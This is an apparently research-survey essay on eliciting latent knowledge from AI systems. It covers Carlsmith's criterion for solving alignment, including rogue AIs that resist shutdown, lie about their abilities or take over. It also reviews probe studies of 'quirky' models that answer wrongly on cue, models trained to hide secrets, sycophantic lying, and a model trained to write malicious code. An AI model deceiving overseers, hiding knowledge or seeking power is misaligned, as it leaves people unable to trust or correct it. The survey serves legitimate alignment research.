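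A reporter could avoid such cases by stopping before a concept breaks down, but according to the post, knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people value. In the discussion below, a reply defending the post gives the example of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth, and it starves. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't understand why it died. Nobody would mind if the same thing happened to a diamond, and neither the dog nor the diamond is harmed by being turned around or moved to another room. A reporter has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds to tell which of these changes matter.

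One reader pointed out that a method can keep adding cases forever without reaching all of them. Suppose a program can tell whether short essays are about astrology. It can handle slightly longer ones by deleting a blank space from the end, and then repeat the step. Each round adds new cases, but the program only learns to ignore blank spaces. A defender of the post conceded that the argument may need a stronger requirement, for example that each round solves some share of the remaining cases.

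Another reader calculated that a reporter that made one error in 1,024 cases would almost certainly mislabel something over about half a million rounds. The same arithmetic applies to the chain of delegates. The person who replied accepted that a guarantee of perfect accuracy wasn't very reasonable.

Several readers objected that repetition can't create information, so whatever information the reporter ends up with must already have been in the original examples and its starting assumptions. The reply was that this is true but leaves open how much the examples contain, which is the question the post was meant to raise.

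The reply most relevant to delegation was that the reporter can answer "ambiguous". It has to recognise easy cases, solve some hard but clear ones, and decline the rest. An AI looking for a plan can then choose one that gets a clearly good answer. For example, to make sure nobody burns in a volcano, the AI doesn't have to decide which arrangements of molecules count as people, because it can aim for a world where the question doesn't come up. A similar objection was that the post starts with questions that have objective answers but draws its conclusions from cases where the question has become unclear.

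These replies are a strong defence of narrow elicitation, which was never meant to answer every question. They don't fully address the dog example, because the owner thinks "Is the dog healthy?" is a clear question and wouldn't expect the answer "ambiguous". ARC's interest in histories offers a better defence. The dog looks healthy because a robot has rebuilt all of it, not for the usual reason, and an honest reporter could tell the owner that.

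But an unusual history isn't always bad. A woman with epilepsy, for example, might have a brain implant that prevents her seizures, so she isn't "unaltered". An AI that rejects everyone whose neurons are influenced by a machine would reject her. To reject only the alterations that people would object to, it would have to know what they object to. The delegation procedure has an advantage here over a fixed definition of safety, because the AI can report the fact that she has an implant and let her judge whether she trusts herself with it.

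She can do this only for alterations that she asks about or that the AI chooses to mention. A brain changes in countless ways from one day to the next, and a full list would be useless to her. Someone has to decide which changes are worth reporting, as with the report on the river. So plain facts can be separated from values when a person judges a fact, but not completely when someone chooses which facts to give her.

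### Carlsmith's criterion

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets a less demanding goal than a good far future. On his definition, people solve the problem if they avoid a loss of control, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, build superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely. This definition doesn't require an AI that shares human values. By "superintelligent" he means vastly better than human experts at almost any intellectual task.

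An AI has gone rogue, in his terms, if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. A loss of control occurs when this happens on such a scale that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, whether or not they work together.

Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from two other ways of not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and handle it if they build them without losing control but can't safely use the agents' main abilities. In either case, they might still get the benefits by other means, such as AIs only somewhat more capable than people. He calls staying safe but missing the benefits "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if necessary.

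His standard also doesn't require that people could safely build the most powerful AI possible, or even that they will keep control for the next few decades. "Access" to the benefits means only that some humans could obtain them if they chose to. The standard can still be met if an AI could cure cancer but nobody asks it to, or if a totalitarian government uses its AI mainly for bad ends. It covers only whether rogue AIs have taken power and whether makers can use their AIs, not whether the future is good.

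This leaves much less to translate. Nobody has to score a whole future, and most of what the criterion requires is close to ARC's plain questions, such as whether people are alive, whether anyone has threatened them, and whether a new drug shrinks tumours and what else it does. Carlsmith adds that losses of control are typically so flagrant that almost everyone watching would see something going horribly wrong.

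The criterion is hard to check by observation. An AI that can fake a camera's picture of a diamond might also fake pictures of a peaceful city, and then people would need a reporter to learn about even a flagrant takeover. The criterion also depends on things less visible than violence. We have to know what an AI's designers intended and what the AI is trying to do to tell whether it has gone rogue, and we can't use it safely without knowing whether it is doing the task the way we wanted.

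"Voluntary" may be the hardest word to translate. Carlsmith doesn't count voluntarily handing power to AIs as losing control, but he does count losing control through flagrant manipulation. Suppose that over 30 years, AI advisers persuade the citizens of a country to let AIs run its courts, army and government. The citizens approve each step in an honest vote, and no adviser says anything false. A list of everything the advisers said wouldn't settle whether the citizens gave up power freely or the AIs talked them out of it. This is the same question as whether the man who saw the advertisement really values paperclips.

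A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier notes raised a similar case, in which AIs with strange goals gain legal rights and lawfully accumulate most of the wealth and political power while humans still thrive. Carlsmith answered that he would call this a takeover, and that whether it was bad depended partly on how valuable the resulting future was. That answer makes the criterion depend again on a judgment of the whole future, which it was supposed to avoid. He added that the exchange was pushing him towards counting only uncooperative takeovers. The later essay is closer to this second view, so it needs less translation, but people who care about what the AIs eventually do with their power may find it too lenient.

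In the same notes, Carlsmith suggested that an "honest oracle", an AI that truthfully answers questions to the best of its ability, would give people most of what they could learn about their own considered values. They could ask it whether a plan would lead to something they would immediately regret if they knew about it, or what ten copies of them would conclude after a long debate. They would still have to decide which of these hypothetical verdicts to follow. He noted that this takes more than narrow elicitation, because many of the questions are about situations that will never occur.

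He also pointed out that people get along every day without knowing what anyone's values would be after ideal reflection. They follow shared norms and avoid treating others in ways they would plainly hate. A commenter replied that this works only because we can seldom change other people's circumstances drastically. The norms against lying and poisoning wells developed among people who could do roughly the same things to each other. A superintelligent AI could do things to people that no norm yet covers, and whoever had to judge those actions would again have to decide which future self to trust, as in the example of the woman and her delegates.

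## Language models trained to answer wrongly

The delegates and the honest oracle both depend on an AI that answers plain questions truthfully. Researchers have tested a small part of this on real language models. They choose questions whose answers they know, find or build a model that answers some of them falsely, and try to read the true answers from its activations, the numbers its internal units take on as it processes text.

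### Linear probes and contrast pairs

The usual instrument is a linear probe. When a language model reads a sentence, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers. Call one such list φ. The probe multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true:

*p* = σ(θ·φ + *b*).

Here θ is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, an experimenter gives the model many sentences that she has labelled true or false, and adjusts θ and *b*, but not the language model, until true sentences get a high *p* and false ones a low *p*. A weighted sum is too simple to compute whether a city is in France, so if the probe answers such questions correctly, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed.

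Many experiments use contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two texts that give opposite answers to the same question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false, but they also end in different words. To remove the effect of the last word, experimenters average the activations for all the texts that end in "Yes" and subtract this average from each of those texts' activations, then do the same for "No". They hope that the main difference left within each pair is the difference between true and false.

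### Looking for truth without labels

Labels come from people, who can be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore trained a probe without any. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability *p*⁺ and the "No" text a probability *p*⁻, the two should add up to 1. For each pair, training minimizes

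[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency. A probe could make it zero by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01. Giving 0.5 to both results in a loss of 0.25, and giving 0.9 to both results in a loss of 1.45. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading made it more accurate. They also describe a way to settle this, in principle, without labels.

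The method assumes that some direction in the space of activations separates true statements from false ones. This requires the model to be able to judge whether a statement is true, and to do so while reading it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when these conditions hold. They also assume that few other features of a text are consistent in the way truth is. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method also implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the subtraction.

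Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions about subjects such as film reviews, short stories and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

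Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model still represented correct answers that it didn't give. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused the model without making it imitate mistakes, and they didn't test a model that was lying.

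### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. If *h* is 1 for questions with any given yes-or-no feature, such as having an even number of letters, and 0 for the rest, then a probe that sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is zero. This means that if CCS finds truth, something other than the loss must explain why, such as how prominent truth is in the activations. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such feature or that training would find it.

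Farquhar and colleagues then made other features prominent. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels fell to chance (50%) on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

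In a more realistic version, the prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gives her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a probe could do this by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, without representing anything about Alice's beliefs. That explanation doesn't fit another of their experiments, in which the prompt only explains that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers on new texts about companies, although the two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

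A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the information, but CCS had found a different feature. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features that behave like truth are few enough for people to list them and choose the right one, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. ARC's human simulator is the case where the beliefs are those of the person asking.

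### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give wrong answers on cue. They took eight pretrained models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

A quirky model is trained to answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake if the name is Bob. (These are not the Alice and Bob of the theorem on natural latents.) In addition problems, Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 45 + 32 = 87. He also thinks that the capital of a region is its most populous city, and that a product review is positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

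Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered several possibilities. The model might represent only the answer that the character in the prompt would give, in which case no probe could recover the truth when the character is Bob. Or it might represent the truth with either character and change only its output.

The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two answers differ on prompts with Bob.

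They scored the probes by AUROC, a measure of ranking. If we pick one true and one false example at random, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the true one the higher score. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. They then asked how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. In the harder version of the test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, ranked by a measure such as the size of the numbers in a sum.

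| Probing method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (uses labels) | 89% | 75% |
| Difference between average true and false activations, on contrast pairs (uses labels) | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts (uses labels) | 81% | 68% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

These figures are shares of the gap between the floor and ceiling AUROC, not accuracies. On the hard questions, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, so it ranked a false example above a true one about one time in five.

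When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's own prompts, it recovered 98% of the gap. The model therefore still contained almost all the missing information, and a good translation existed, but training on easy cases didn't quite find it. This is a small, measurable example of the difference between proving that a translation exists and having one.

Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what Bob was about to say instead. Mallen and colleagues used only Alice's prompts to choose the layer, taking the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe. CCS seldom switched to Bob's answers. But it did much worse when they trained it on every prompt, including Bob's hard ones, and recovered only 15% of the gap, even though a method that needs no labels ought to benefit from cases that nobody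 can label.

The study also tested a simple form of ARC's anomaly detection. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Part of that performance might come from the different name in the prompt. But the detector was nearly perfect on most tasks where the model's answers for the two characters clearly differed, and weaker where they hardly differed, which suggests that it also responded to the change in the answers.

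Quirky models are an easy test in some ways. Bob's mistakes follow short rules, and Mallen and colleagues taught them to the model after it had learned most of what it knew, using a training method that changes a model only slightly. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap rather than 76% (an average that leaves out the largest model).

### Labels that predict each other

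Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, returned to the problem of doing without labels and got far better results than CCS. They don't look at activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. Its score for a set of labels is

α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

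where *y*ᵢ is the label on example *x*ᵢ, *P* is the model's own probability for that label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the examples are solutions to maths problems. If the labels mark the correct solutions "true", the model can recognise the pattern and predict each label from the rest. If the labels are random, it can't. The contradictions term rules out cases such as two different answers to one problem both counting as true. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time. The researchers then train the model on the labels it ends up with.

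The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for the maths problems and with 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. In the Alpaca task, the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Task | No labels (Wen and colleagues) | Training on given labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
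| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

(The given labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and the judgments of individual people for Alpaca.)

In another task, the model reads two blog posts and must identify which one a man wrote. People got this right 60% of the time. The method reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels, so it wasn't just reproducing human judgments. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with labels the model had produced this way. On average it matched an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, but it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

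In a deliberately unfair task, the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has no particular connection to the sun. So the method can find a concept only if the model already associates it strongly with the words in the prompt. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this result. It describes coherence methods as a way of staying close to the pretrained model, which is the best practical summary of the data available.

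These models hadn't been trained to mislead anyone, which matters for a method that relies on a model's own predictions. Bob's rule for addition is as regular as real addition, so his labels also predict each other very well. If the method were applied to a quirky model with Bob in every prompt, it would probably choose Bob's labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test questions make methods of this kind look better than they are. In most of these tests, true and false examples are equally common, no feature is more prominent than truth, and the model has a definite answer to every question. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties, and no method they tried did reliably well on any of the datasets. Methods that learn from easy questions, like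 the probes in the quirky experiment, had the same trouble. Combining methods helped only partly. Fabien Roger worked on both this paper and the method of Wen and colleagues.

### Models that keep a secret

A quirky model gives wrong answers to general questions. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, instead trained models to use one particular fact while denying that they know it. One model, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man) but says it has no information about the user's gender. A second gives hints about a secret word that it never says. A third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction written in a simple code but won't reveal the instruction.

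A smaller language model then acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret. It is told what kind of secret to look for, so for gender it only has to choose between two answers. Some auditors are given information from the audited model's activations. For example, the logit lens shows which words an intermediate layer is closest to producing, and these sometimes include words such as "woman" even while the audited model denies knowing the gender.

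Such information usually helped, but a much cruder method worked better. The experimenters wrote the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this and a similar method, the auditor identified the user's gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. Both methods worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it.

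Cywiński and colleagues explain that the activations were less useful because a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret. The activations may therefore not contain the secret when the model refuses. Burns and colleagues' assumption that the model is actively judging the statement fails here. A reporter that reads an AI's internal state may have to do so while the AI is using the fact to plan, rather than while someone is questioning it.

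The study also corrected a mistake in an earlier draft, where two kinds of model had trained on almost nothing except their secret. This left such strong traces in their activations that the secret seemed far easier to read than it should have been. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The mistake is a reason for caution about all models built for such tests, including the single-word model in the group's earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), where both kinds of method had worked.

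### How far a probe carries over

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to test whether a probe that works on one kind of falsehood works on others. Probes for any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying got an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below the chance level of 0.5, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones.

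Sycophancy was closer to the other kinds in the base models, and the training that turns them into chat assistants seems to move it to a different direction in the activations. This is discouraging because sycophancy resembles the risk with an outcome definition, which is that an AI reports whatever its judge will approve of. According to the paper, a direction common to all the kinds might still exist even though these probes did not find it.

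The style of a text can affect a probe's accuracy as much as the kind of lie does. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a well-known probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly when the same model is chatting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a finding that changing only the style reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. It also cites work in which probes became less accurate after a model had learned to deceive by being rewarded for it. In another test it describes, probes trained on instructed lies could detect uninstructed lies in one model but not in another, whose reasoning didn't match its final answers.

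Other researchers have replaced the linear probe with a trained decoder that reads activations and answers questions about them in words. This is much closer to ARC's idea of a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two such decoders, but instead trains a second persona inside the model so that the persona can draw directly on the model's internal state. All of these methods still have to learn from examples that someone can check.

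### What the experiments leave tied

The quirky models are good evidence that a network can hold the right answer in a readable form while giving a wrong one, which nobody could take for granted in 2021. But the translation involved is modest. The experimenters wrote each question in English, and the probe only had to find one bit, true or false. Nobody had to discover which of the model's variables stood for a sum or a capital city. In the river example, this is like asking the predictor "Is there solvent in the water?" after somebody has already thought to check for solvent.

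The experiments also separate truth from the model's output, but not from what a well-informed person would believe. Alice's answers are correct, and they are the answers the experimenters would give, even on the hard questions. A direct translator and a human simulator would therefore score the same on all of these tests. Mallen and colleagues don't define truth, but suggest looking for a representation that agrees with confident human judgments, is useful to the model and doesn't change when someone rephrases the question. A good enough model of human belief could meet all three criteria.

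Some of Wen and colleagues' results go further, though in every case somebody already knew the right answers. The right answers on TruthfulQA differ from what many people believe, but experts had written down the facts behind them long before. The model also identified bloggers' gender from their posts better than the people it was compared with, and there the correct answers came from the bloggers themselves.

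Work on lie detection has the same limit built into its definitions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it then gets a statement wrong that it normally gets right. Experimenters need to know the right answer to apply this label.

### A test for facts that people can't check

Researchers can score a probe only on facts that someone eventually learns, but they could hide those facts from the people who build the probe. Mallen and colleagues describe a version of this called sandwiching, in which experts know the answers and the people trying to get them from the model don't. In the river example, a laboratory could measure the solvent in 200 rivers and keep the results secret, while labellers would see only video. The researchers would train a probe on the rivers where video is enough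 to label them correctly, record its answers for the rest, and then compare those answers with the laboratory's results.

The labellers would have to be confident but wrong about some of the rivers. Otherwise a human simulator would do as well as a direct translator. The training data should also include a few of these wrong labels, because ARC's example of ten wrong labels suggests that even a small number can favour the simulator.

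The researchers would also need separate evidence that the model has information about the solvent. They could check whether it predicts something that depends on the solvent, such as how many fish will die next spring, more accurately than the video alone would allow. Without this evidence, they couldn't tell whether a failed probe had missed the information or there was none to find. The set should also include rivers about which the model has no definite answer, to see whether the probe reports a confident one anyway.

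The test should use a search to find plans that the probe rates as good, and then measure what those plans do. Average scores would not be enough, because a search for plans can pick out cases that the probe gets wrong, as in the heart pill example.

Passing the test would show only that a probe works on facts that someone can eventually measure. Researchers could sort such facts by how long they take to check, from a minute to a year, and see how quickly the probe gets worse. The drop in the quirky models from 89% on ordinary questions to 75% on hard ones is one such comparison. The nameless effect in the valley can't be tested this way, because the laboratory has no measurement of it to seal.

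## Whether trained networks use human concepts

The probe experiments all start with a question that people already know how to ask. Translation would be much easier if networks learned human concepts on their own, because researchers would then only have to find them. Researchers have looked for such shared concepts by comparing networks with one another and with people.

### Neighbouring pictures and neighbouring captions

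Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. To compare two networks, the researchers find the *k* pictures nearest to a given picture in each network's space and calculate what share of them the two networks have in common. They average this share over all the pictures, so a score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour.

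Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did best on a range of tasks also agreed most with each other. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, and measured what share of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance on a set of 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

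They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also describe an idealized world where convergence follows mathematically. Each event in it produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same one. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best solution gives each observation *a* a list of numbers *f*(*a*) such that

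*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + *c*,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together and *c* is a constant. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 8. It is log 8 for pictures and for sentences alike, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same similarities.

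The assumption behind this fails for the river below the coatings factory, because the video would be the same whether the river was clean or contained a colourless solvent. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their data carry the same information. Consistent with this, they found that language models agreed better with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

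Even if convergence in this sense were perfect, we would still need to do some translating. The dot products *f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) stay the same if we rotate all the points together, so they don't determine which direction in the space stands for what.

### What survives a correction for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that much of the apparent convergence could come from the size of the networks. Some measures of similarity compare all the points at once instead of only neighbours, and these can make wider networks look more alike even when they have nothing in common. If two networks produce independent random lists of *d*₁ and *d*₂ numbers for each of *n* examples, the total squared covariance between them averages *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1) instead of zero. Deeper networks can also look more alike, because researchers usually compare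 every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 40 layers give 960 comparisons, any of which could score highly by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. A real score *s* then becomes

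max[(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how closely each similarity measure followed the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (compares all points at once) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (compares all points at once) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

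The networks therefore increasingly place the same items near each other, but the distances don't match, even between neighbouring items. Huh and colleagues had expected a simple function to be enough to translate between two aligned networks. If only the neighbourhoods match, rotating and rescaling one space won't produce the other, and the translation has to stretch some regions more than others.

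*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between local and global agreement is hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a result by Koepke and colleagues that local agreement, measured by the overlap in *k* nearest neighbours, falls sharply when the set of examples grows but *k* stays fixed, and is stable if *k* grows with the set. In a larger set, a beach's ten nearest neighbours are more like that beach. So the networks seem to agree about broad groups, such as beaches and kitchens, and much less about fine differences within a group, such as the difference between a clean river and a slightly contaminated one.

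*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share structure but denies that they are converging on reality, arguing that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation and so can't be what representations converge to. Translation doesn't require settling this dispute. It matters more whether networks also share this structure with humans, and there is some evidence that they can. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models place colours in roughly the arrangement that people perceive, even though the models learned from text. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gave a similar arrangement.

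But the networks in these comparisons learned from pictures people took and sentences people wrote. Developers also often try to imitate human reasoning, which Huh and colleagues note could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues don't expect single-purpose systems to converge, and a predictor that has only modelled a coatings factory might be such a system.

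### Chess concepts that people lacked

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations emerged during training. This is better evidence for shared concepts than a language model can give, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy them from. However, AlphaZero and humans had the same board and rules, so the result shows only that two learners with the same problem can arrive at similar concepts.

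*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be right, but accuracy could also fall because the network still has the concept in a form the detectors miss, or because it has finished using the concept and is choosing a move.

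If a network has concepts that people lack, perhaps people can learn them. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They used convex optimization to search AlphaZero's activations for directions that might represent concepts, without specifying the concepts in advance. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI and it contained information that human games don't. For each remaining concept, they chose example positions with solutions and showed these to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

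All four grandmasters solved such positions better after studying the examples. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. The improvement might partly reflect practice with AlphaZero's style of play, and a player can get better at choosing moves without being able to say what the moves have in common. The researchers also discarded whatever they couldn't teach to another AI, so we can't infer from the grandmasters' success how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

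Still, this is the closest anyone has come to teaching the judge a concept for the effect in the valley that has no name. The grandmasters could assess a chess concept by whether it helped to win games, and everybody agrees on what counts as winning. The judge would have no such agreed standard.

### Words that a model is ready to use

Language models are more directly connected to human concepts because they output human words. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal patterns a model is ready to put into words. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

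Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, measures what a small change to the activations in one layer does to the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(layer, *t*)], with *t*′ at or after *t*.

Here *h* is the list of activations and *t* is a position in the text. Combining *J* with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Activations that point in the direction for "spider" make the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular prompt.

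Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers define the J-space as the patterns that a small number of directions, usually no more than 25, can form. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

The model also uses these directions for words it doesn't output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it outputs 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and changed nothing else, the output became 6. Such replacements produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 similar questions for Sonnet 4.5.

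A single direction can affect a model's answers to several questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. The method gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

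To test whether the J-space is special, the researchers also used another method to find each concept's pattern, then split the pattern into the part inside the J-space and the rest. They replaced each part separately and measured the effect on two tasks. In the first, the model has to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and the researchers count how often the replacement word is among its five most likely answers. In the second, the model answers questions like the one about the spider, and they count how often its top answer changes to the one the replacement should produce.

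| What the researchers replaced | Naming an item | Answering through an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept's pattern inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |

When they also stopped the outside part from influencing the J-space in later layers, its effect fell to zero in the first task and to 6% in the second.

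### What lies outside the verbalizable part

In the naming task, about 93% of the variation in a concept's pattern lay outside the J-space. That portion could include grammar, position in the text, and concepts that the basic lens misses because they take more than one word to name, so the figure doesn't mean that 93% of the model's concepts are foreign to people. But the model does use some of what lies outside the J-space.

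In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The same pattern held across eight passages. Similarly, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude still used correct grammar and recalled simple facts when its J-space was blocked, but lost its higher-order functions.

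So a model can represent the same fact in two forms and use only one of them to answer questions about it. Suppose the factory's predictor is a language model, and "solvent" in its J-space determines what it says about the river, while another pattern determines which valves it opens. A reporter that reads only the J-space, even perfectly, could give a false account of the plan.

The lens also can't show how human the model's concepts are, because it can only output words from the model's vocabulary. For the nameless effect, it might return "calm", "memory" and "attachment" without showing that all three stand in for a single concept. The lens does detect things that don't appear in the model's output, such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code.

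### Honesty as a test case

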